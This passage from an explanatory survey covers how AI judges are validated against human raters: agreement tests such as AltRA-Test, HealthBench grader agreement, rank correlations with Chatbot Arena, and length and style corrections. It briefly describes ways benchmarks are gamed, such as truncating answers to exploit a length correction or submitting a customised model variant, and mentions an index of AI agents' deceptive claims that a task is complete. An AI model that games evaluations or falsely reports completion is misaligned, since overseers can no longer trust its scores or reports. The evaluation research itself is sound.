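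He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed a "statistical Turing test". For each rater in turn, the test replaces all of that rater's labels with the model's and recalculates alpha for the group. The model passes if the average change in alpha, in either direction, is reliably smaller than a set margin. That margin is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

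GPT-4o mini passed the test on film ratings but failed it on the truthfulness of political statements. On the statements, agreement (alpha) was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 when the model replaced one person, so the model failed more because the size of the change was uncertain than because agreement visibly changed. Even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, because the test replaced one person at a time in a group of 43, and one bad rater has little effect on the overall agreement of a group that large.

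The film result is also somewhat doubtful because its *p*-value tended to fall as He and colleagues increased the number of random resamples. Resampling the same ratings more often adds no evidence about the model, so it should make a *p*-value more stable rather than systematically smaller.

### AltRA-Test

All the tests described so far follow particular people across many items. On Chatbot Arena and most crowdsourcing platforms, different people rate different items, and many published datasets don't record who gave which rating. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test for these cases. It needs at least three human labels per item but no information about who gave them:

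1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items from the dataset.

2. Draw three human labels for each sampled item and calculate alpha for this all-human panel.

3. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's label and calculate alpha again.

4. Allow a small loss. With three labels per item, the default margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), so replacing a person may increase disagreement by at most 10%.

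5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The judge passes if the loss is smaller than the margin in at least 95% of the samples.

If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. If human alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.89. The test is therefore stricter when people agree more. Unlike the statistical Turing test, it accepts a judge that raises the panel's agreement.

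Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models can't handle every medium, which left 201 pairings of model and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 pairings (35%). With each model's best prompt for each dataset, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure probably overstates how often judges should pass, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

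Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 between people but at most 0.61 when the panel included a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompts.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, models that passed with 300 items could typically have passed with about 111. That figure excludes models that never passed, so 111 items may not be enough in every case.

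Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. When human alpha was below 0.1, a simulated judge that labelled at random sometimes passed, because there was hardly any agreement for it to lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that threshold, including preferences between generated videos (0.04) and between synthetic voices (0.01).

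A judge can also match the raters as a whole but not a particular group of them. On the DICES dataset of safety ratings, four models passed when the panels came from all the raters. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A company that wants its safety filter to reflect every group's views must test each group separately, which requires at least three ratings per item from that group.

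### How much worse than a person is acceptable

None of these tests can decide how good a judge needs to be. The researcher decides that by choosing a margin:

| Test | Default tolerance |
|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | A shortfall of 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the type of rater |
| *Judge's Verdict* | One standard deviation of the human kappas |
| Statistical Turing test | A fraction of the difference between two human groups |
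| AltRA-Test | 10% more disagreement |

Changing the tolerance can change the conclusion. In the alternative annotator test, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. In *Judge's Verdict*, the top tier grew from 18 models to 27 and then 33 as the limit on *z* rose from 0.5 to 1 and then 1.96.

The alternative annotator test is most lenient when the human raters are experts. Its developers reason that replacing experts saves more money and that experts are reliable enough for a meaningful comparison. This makes sense for a research team that can't afford more expert labels, but much less sense for a hospital, where experts are expensive partly because mistakes are dangerous. A hospital should base its margin of leniency on the harm an extra mistake could do, even if the judge then fails the test.

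Some rules are also easier to satisfy with less data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an AI grader with three senior physicians. The grader passed if it scored at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. A smaller study has a wider interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet. The alternative annotator test and AltRA-Test avoid this problem because they require evidence that the judge is good enough, so greater uncertainty makes them harder to pass.

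Choosing weak raters, like choosing a generous margin, makes the test easier to pass. If the raters are careless, a mediocre judge can easily match them. Researchers should therefore publish who the raters were and how well they agreed, and set the margin before they see the judge's results.

### Finding bad items

A judge can agree well with human raters overall and still detect rare problems very poorly. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied benchmarks made of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. The benchmark's makers label one sentence in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable. A language model gets credit if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

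Some of these labels are questionable. One English pair is "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". The makers intended the first to be acceptable, but only half of the people asked chose it. Tang and Qu counted a pair as bad if no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. They found 19 bad pairs among 348 in English and 112 among 1,693 in Quebec French.

Three models then checked the pairs in place of people. In one version they chose the better sentence, as the people had done, and in another they rated each sentence separately. The researchers compared them with panels of one, three and five people and used the remaining people's votes as the reference. The English results were:

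| Checker | Agreement with the remaining people | Bad pairs found | F1 for bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90% | 39% | 0.25 |

Gemini scored higher on agreement than a panel of five people, but only about 5% of the pairs were bad, so a checker that approved every pair would have scored almost as high. When Gemini rated the sentences separately, it found more bad pairs but also rejected more good ones. It had the highest F1 of the AI checkers, but only roughly matched one person.

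No AI checker reached the F1 of a three-person panel in either language. The English evidence is limited because it includes only 19 bad pairs. The best AI checker's F1 was 0.08 below the panel's, but the 95% interval ran from 0.30 below to 0.15 above. The low detection rates are a clearer reason for caution than the exact ranking.

Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on pairs that people considered good. The models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini's ratings had wrongly flagged than on the others. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. An AI checker can therefore make a benchmark easier by removing good items that language models find hard. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the distortion would matter most to someone measuring how well a model had mastered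 the grammar.

### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses an AI grader to check replies against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI compared the grader's judgments with those of physicians who had assessed the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the comparison included 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians.

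HealthBench's main measure for its grader is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgments, but a grader that always output "met" would have a macro F1 of only 0.44. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this score reflects disagreement among the physicians more than a weakness of the grader. At least two physicians assessed each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so a perfect score was impossible, as it is on MT-Bench when votes are split.

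That argument correctly rules out a perfect score, but it doesn't show that 0.709 is close to the maximum. The published totals allow a rough estimate of the maximum, assuming every case had exactly two physicians, as 94% did. One physician scored against the other would get a macro F1 of about 0.68. A grader that matched every unanimous verdict and answered "not met" whenever the physicians split would get about 0.86. GPT-4.1 therefore scores slightly above a typical physician and well below the best possible grader. Human agreement is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because a judge can be more consistent than one person.

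Agreement between human raters can change too. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% of cases with no such gap. They also disagreed on 13% of cases in which the only uncertainty was an open medical question. Supplying the missing facts might therefore raise agreement between physicians, which would give a grader a higher level of agreement to match. The effect is limited, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

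*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports a less favourable result for AI graders. On 52 cases that overlap with the original data, English-language graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to check a grader again before using it on a new selection of cases.

### Mistakes that judges and people share

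Every test that uses human labels as the standard rewards a judge for making the same mistakes as the human raters. In the MT-Bench example about the Federal Reserve, GPT-4 praised an answer that was wrong about interest rates. If three human raters had overlooked the same mistake, GPT-4 would have matched a unanimous panel, and a judge that caught it would have lost credit.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that AltRA-Test can't detect errors that the judge shares with human raters. Adding raters won't help if they all tend to make the same mistake. To detect these errors, a researcher needs some items whose answers were established another way, such as by a calculation, a source document or a deliberately planted error.

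One of the AltRA-Test datasets, a set of small photographs of things like cats and trucks, has both human labels and the original correct answers, so it can be used to check whether the judges that pass the test are as accurate as people. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least this accurate, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, but much weaker evidence that it works for long medical or legal answers, where several raters may miss the same error and there is no answer key.

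## Rank correlation with crowd leaderboards

A developer who uses an AI judge to choose between models needs it to rank them as people would. The usual check is to compare the judge's ranking with a crowd leaderboard, most often Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. A high correlation is good evidence that a benchmark can predict the leaderboard, but much weaker evidence that the judge can assess answers.

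### From votes to a ranking

Each vote on Chatbot Arena compares only two models, and some pairs may never meet. The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one score per model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). It gives each model *i* a strength π_i, and the probability that a user prefers model *i* to model *j* is:

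P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, then A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 67%, and A beats C in 75%. The last figure follows from the other two, even if voters have never compared A and C directly, because the odds multiply (3 to 2 times 2 to 1 is 3 to 1).

Leaderboards usually show strengths on a scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If C is set at 1,000 points, B has 1,120 and A has 1,191.

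Real votes don't fit the formula perfectly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. For example, if each pair gets 100 votes, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 67 times and A beats C 70 times, the best-fitting strengths predict 58, 65 and 72 wins. Each prediction is slightly off, but each model's predicted total matches its actual total: 130 wins for A, 107 for B and 63 for C.

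Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, which change after every vote and therefore depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1,000 points, each vote can move a rating by up to 32 points, and each model wins once, the model that wins first ends at 998.5 and the other at 1,001.5. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order has no effect.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the model assumes that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that preferences are transitive, meaning that if users prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If they instead prefer C to A, no set of strengths can represent all three preferences. Even a model that fit the votes perfectly would reproduce any biases in them.

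### Comparing two rankings

To validate a benchmark, researchers take models ranked on Chatbot Arena, have them answer the benchmark's prompts, and rank them by the judge's verdicts. They then compare this ranking with the Arena's, usually with Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves between the rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two positions and *n* is the number of models, then, without ties:

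ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. If the rankings agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D* pairs, then, again without ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Suppose a benchmark ranks ten models exactly as Chatbot Arena does, except that it reverses the top three. The first and third models are each two places off, so Σ*d*² is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/990, or 0.95. Three of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is (42 − 3) / 45, or 0.87. Despite these high correlations, the benchmark would mislead anyone choosing among the top three models, where its tau is −1.

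If the benchmark instead put the best model fourth and kept the others in order, three pairs would again be in the wrong order and tau would still be 0.87. Rho would fall to 0.93, because it squares each model's change in rank and one model has moved three places.

### How much a few models can show

Many published correlations cover so few models that they are very imprecise. In a comparison based on nine models, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, gave Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, a Spearman correlation of 0.857 with Chatbot Arena. A standard approximation for a 95% confidence interval converts the correlation *r* to another scale:

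*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The interval on that scale is *z* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 1.28 and the margin is 0.80. Converting the ends back to correlations gives an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.97, so the benchmark could be mediocre or excellent. With 38 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.74 to 0.92.

The evidence may be even weaker. Without ties, a rho of 0.857 is impossible with nine models but possible with seven or eight, so one or two of the nine probably had no Arena-Hard score. With seven models, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 0.29. The paper's own method, which has models debate each other in front of a panel of AI judges, scored 0.917 with nine models, which isn't enough to show that it is better than Arena-Hard.

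Some recent papers are more careful. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, found a Kendall's tau of 0.60 between its ranking of five models and LMArena's, and called the figure descriptive rather than statistically significant. A random ordering of five models would reach a tau at least that high about 12% of the time. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes. The correlation was 0.92, but the lower bound of its 95% interval was 0.50. Leaving out one source of real changes lowered the correlation to 0.73.

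### From MT-Bench to Arena-Hard

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues validated GPT-4 as a judge mainly by measuring its agreement with people on individual items from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. As the Arena collected votes on more models, developers could also compare whole rankings with the Arena's.

AlpacaEval, another benchmark from 2023, has 805 instructions. In its later version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a fixed set of answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average probability is the model's win rate. Ranking models by win rate correlated well with the Arena, but developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers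 rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

They used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns the sum into a probability. The model term captures the general difference between the model and the baseline, and the instruction term captures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length term is:

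length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so an extremely long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the judge has a 55% probability of preferring the model. Without the length term, the probability is 40%.

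With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed versions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The correction also created a new way to cheat, which was to cut most of a model's answers to a few characters so that the regression attributed their poor results to length. A safeguard reduced this problem, but truncated GPT-4 answers still got a corrected win rate of 12.2%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected.

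With the length correction, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This means a typical model's rank went from about four places off to about two. The bootstrap *p*-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the rise is promising but uncertain. The correction also reduced the effect of asking for longer answers, which is better evidence that it works because that test changes the answers directly.

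Later in 2024, Li, Chiang and colleagues argued in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that correlation alone was too coarse. They built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled 500 high-scoring prompts from 250 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, in both orders, making 1,000 judgments per model for about $20.

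They also introduced three measures. Separability measures how often a benchmark can tell two models apart, as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement is an average score across model pairs. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the models and agree on which is better, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either can't separate them. With three agreements, one disagreement and two undecided pairs, confidence agreement is (3 − 1) / 6, or 33%. The pair rank Brier score rewards a benchmark for confidence when it picks the better model in a pair and penalizes it for confidence when it picks the wrong one.

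The results for 20 leading models were:

| | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

MT-Bench's rho is almost as high as Arena-Hard's, yet MT-Bench could tell apart only about 43 of the 190 pairs. Rho uses only the final order and ignores how easily a different set of questions could have changed it. (The paper's text gives MT-Bench's confidence agreement as 22.6%, which is its separability in the table.)

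By the stated definition, confidence agreement can't exceed separability, because every undecided pair scores 0. But in the table, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench both have higher confidence agreement than separability, so the calculation probably left out some pairs, perhaps those that the Arena couldn't separate. The large gap between MT-Bench and the other two benchmarks is still informative. However, high separability alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since a program that counted words would also separate most models.

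### One benchmark, several correlations

Papers often report different correlations for the same benchmark. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared 23 models with an Arena ranking adjusted for style, and found that every benchmark it tested had a lower correlation than its makers had reported at release. The table adds its figure for Arena-Hard to those from 2024:

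| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.98 | 38 | Dubois and colleagues |
| | 0.919 | 20 leading models | Li and colleagues |
| | 0.821 | At most nine, from different families | Zhao and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 20 leading models | Li and colleagues |
| | 0.905 | 23 | *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* |
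| | 0.857 | At most nine, from different families | Zhao and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 20 leading models | Li and colleagues |
| | 0.829 | At most nine, from different families | Zhao and colleagues |

A single paper can report several correlations, so a reader needs to know which version of the leaderboard each one refers to. Arena-Hard's best-known result, 98.6%, comes from a comparison with Arena votes on difficult English prompts, after both sides were corrected for length and formatting. Without that correction, the correlation on the difficult prompts was 96.7%. The correlation with all English votes was 93.2%.

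Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied these choices across more than 50 benchmarks and released BenchBench, software for making such comparisons. Agreement depended heavily on the reference benchmark. Over 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities.

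The correlation also depended on which models were compared. Tau between MT-Bench and the Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included. As with agreement on single items, correlations were lower for models close together in the ranking than for a random selection. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. A correlation over models of all sizes is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two of the best.

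A third choice is which statistic to use. Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of positions, was typically about 0.2 higher than tau for the same data, so a 0.8 threshold for high agreement is much easier to meet with Pearson's.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, reporting results separately for close and widely spaced models, and averaging several reference benchmarks. Together, these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Averaging suits a benchmark of general ability, but it is less suitable for a judge meant to predict people's preferences, because the other benchmarks may measure something else.

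They also suggest comparing a benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks, and accepting the benchmark if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below their average. This accounts for how easy it is to get high correlations, but it is lenient, because 84% of benchmarks would pass if the correlations followed a bell curve.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent results vary widely. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 66 models judge one another's answers and gave more weight to the votes of higher-ranked models. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena's. *League of LLMs* (2025) also has models judge one another, but its mathematics ranking had a correlation of only 0.71 with the Arena's.

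*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined the choice of anchor, the fixed opponent that a judge compares every model with. Tau with the Arena's text leaderboard averaged 0.48 across anchors, which means the judge and the voters disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Tau was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat, so changing only the anchor can noticeably change the correlation.

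The older benchmarks are still in use with newer judges. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework, ran AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench on eight open models with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. It also estimated each model's Arena score by having Gemma judge 1,000 comparisons based on Arena data. Qwen3.5-9B came first on every benchmark and on the estimated Arena score. Because Gemma produced both sets of results, their agreement does not validate the judge against people.

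### High correlations without a judge

A benchmark can correlate highly with Chatbot Arena without using an AI judge. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, logic puzzles and correcting typos in scientific abstracts. A computer marks the answers without assessing whether they are pleasant or helpful. The models' scores still correlated at 0.91 with their Arena scores and 0.88 with their Arena-Hard scores.

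This is probably because stronger models tend to be better at almost everything. Across the 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* also found uniformly high correlations across 32 models and 89 benchmarks. If a benchmark and the Arena each have a correlation of 0.95 with general capability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

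Yin and colleagues compared both kinds of benchmark with Chatbot Arena:

| Benchmark | Judge | Rho, 15 models | Rho, 66 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized Arena | All the models | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| MixEval | None | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | One model | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| LiveBench | None | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| WildBench | One model | 0.894 | 0.910 |
| MMLU-Pro | None | 0.952 | 0.897 |
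| HELM Lite | None | 0.725 | 0.750 |

MixEval, whose questions have fixed answers but resemble what users ask, correlated more strongly with crowd rankings than both single-judge benchmarks did. A correlation of 0.93 is therefore not enough to show that a judge adds anything.

Combining an AI judge's ranking with results from a test that needs no judge can bring it closer to the crowd's ranking. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as "write more than 300 words". In the 2025 comparison of 23 models, averaging each model's Arena-Hard and IFEval ranks raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.905 to 0.946.

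Not every test without an AI judge matches Arena rankings closely, though. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, combined mostly multiple-choice questions into one score. It had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena scores but a rank correlation of only 0.69. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that benchmarks scored by AI judges tracked human preferences closely but were only weakly correlated with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These judges must be picking up something besides general capability, which could be helpfulness or a preference for certain styles that they share with voters.

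One way to look for that extra information is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely a judge's scores follow the Arena's after accounting for a benchmark without a judge:

partial *r* = (*r*_JA − *r*_JL × *r*_AL) / √((1 − *r*_JL²)(1 − *r*_AL²))

Here J is the benchmark with a judge, A is the Arena and L is the benchmark without a judge. LiveBench's figures give an *r*_JL of 0.88 and an *r*_AL of 0.91. The partial correlation would be 0.66 if J's correlation with A were 0.93, 0.25 if it were 0.85, and about zero if it were 0.80. The calculation needs all three correlations from the same models, and with only 10 or 20 models the result will be imprecise.

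A more direct test is to change the judge and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 20 models:

| Judge | Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 0.965 |

The models' general capability was the same in every row, so the differences must come from the judges. A poor judge can spoil a ranking, and a high correlation is evidence that the judge is not that poor. Prompts can matter just as much. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 250 random prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations gave a correlation of 0.455, while 250 prompts chosen for their quality gave 0.915. The correlation therefore reflects the combination of judge, prompts and models.

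The reason for the correlation matters a lot to someone who wants to use the judge to grade individual answers, but hardly at all to someone who only wants a cheap forecast of a new model's place on the leaderboard.

### Tuning a judge to match the leaderboard

A correlation is also weaker evidence if the developers used it to design the benchmark. Suppose they try 20 judge prompts on the same ten models, and every prompt has a true correlation of 0.80. If the estimates varied independently, the highest of the 20 would typically be about 0.95. In practice, the estimates share the same models, so the highest is inflated by less, but it is still likely to be too high.

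Dubois and colleagues compared their length correction with two alternatives, partly by how well each correlated with Chatbot Arena. The alternatives scored 0.95 and 0.96, and one was the best of several variations. The chosen method's 0.98 may therefore be slightly inflated. Arena-Hard's 0.965 for two judges together may be inflated for the same reason if the researchers picked the pair because each judge had done well on those 20 models.

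The remedy is to finalize the judge, the prompt and the corrections first, then calculate the correlation on models that weren't used to choose them. New models appear often enough to make this practical. Later votes on the old models are a weaker substitute because the models are the same. Even a high correlation on new models doesn't show how the judge would score answers written specifically to earn high scores from it.

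## What crowd votes measure and how far they can serve as a standard

An AI judge that matches Chatbot Arena is only as good a guide to quality as the site's votes. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, first described it when it had about 240,000 votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported more than 3 million votes and over 400 public models.

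Arena now also runs a paid evaluation service, which by June 2026 was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Its customers include companies whose models Arena ranks, which is a possible conflict of interest.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena asks voters to choose the answer that best fits their needs. Its *How It Works* gives no other criterion and no instruction to check facts. Arena shows the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. According to its *FAQ*, anyone can take part and vote as often as they like. Voters use the models for free and face no penalty for a careless choice.

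This arrangement has advantages over a panel of hired raters. Someone who asks for an email to their landlord knows better than any rater whether the draft meets their needs. New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't simply train their models on a fixed set of test questions. With many votes, the careless ones partly cancel out, and no researcher has to decide in advance how much humour or detail should count. Even the leaderboard's best-known critics, Singh, Nan and colleagues, accept that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if done right.

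But the voters are not a representative sample of the public, and they don't submit a representative range of work tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues report that Arena's users lean towards developers. One set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which ruled out many tasks involving long documents.

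The mix of prompts changes too. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a model's standing could rise or fall even if the model stayed the same. Many prompts are also repeats. Removing duplicates from 197,217 conversations that Cohere received through the site cut the number of prompts by about 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

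### What a vote can miss

A vote records which answer a user preferred at the time of reading. When two answers give different dates for a tax deadline, most people who asked won't know which is right, so unless they look it up they will choose by tone, detail or apparent confidence. A vote also can't reflect whether code fails a month later. A user who wants help with something dangerous may well vote against the model that refuses.

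Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters penalise mistakes. They generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Wu and Aji planted the flaws themselves, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between style and votes. It doesn't show how often Arena's voters favour factually wrong answers, because those voters choose their own questions and sometimes know the subject well.

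*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That is fair for the tax example, but it goes too far for an email the user can assess or a program they can run.

Arena has started to measure some of what votes miss. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

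### Style control

Voters also tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers relative to their total:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

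Answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised these differences (*z*) and estimated a coefficient (γ) for each:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength_A − strength_B + Σγ*z*)

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headers and 0.056 for bold text, probably because long answers tend to contain more formatting.

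A small advantage in each vote can move a model a long way when many models have similar scores:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

People disagree about whether this removes a bias or part of an answer's quality. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a user who prefers it isn't making a mistake. Length can also go with correctness. In LMSYS's example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give an answer that is both longer and better. The regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from that of the reasoning, so it may take away credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised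 trials.

The uncorrected scores are probably better for predicting which chatbot people will enjoy. The corrected scores are better for comparing content, but they still summarise preferences. Style control makes no adjustment between a wrong answer and a right one if they have the same length and formatting.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the correction, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked to be made fun of. This evidence is also observational, so the more cheerful models may also have given better answers.

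### The dispute over Llama 4

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped after the tone correction. It had already caused a dispute in April 2025 because the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released for download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said the experimental version had been customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons for public review, changed its rules and said it would add the downloadable version. The votes may have been sincere, but they did not measure the model that developers could use.

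### The Leaderboard Illusion

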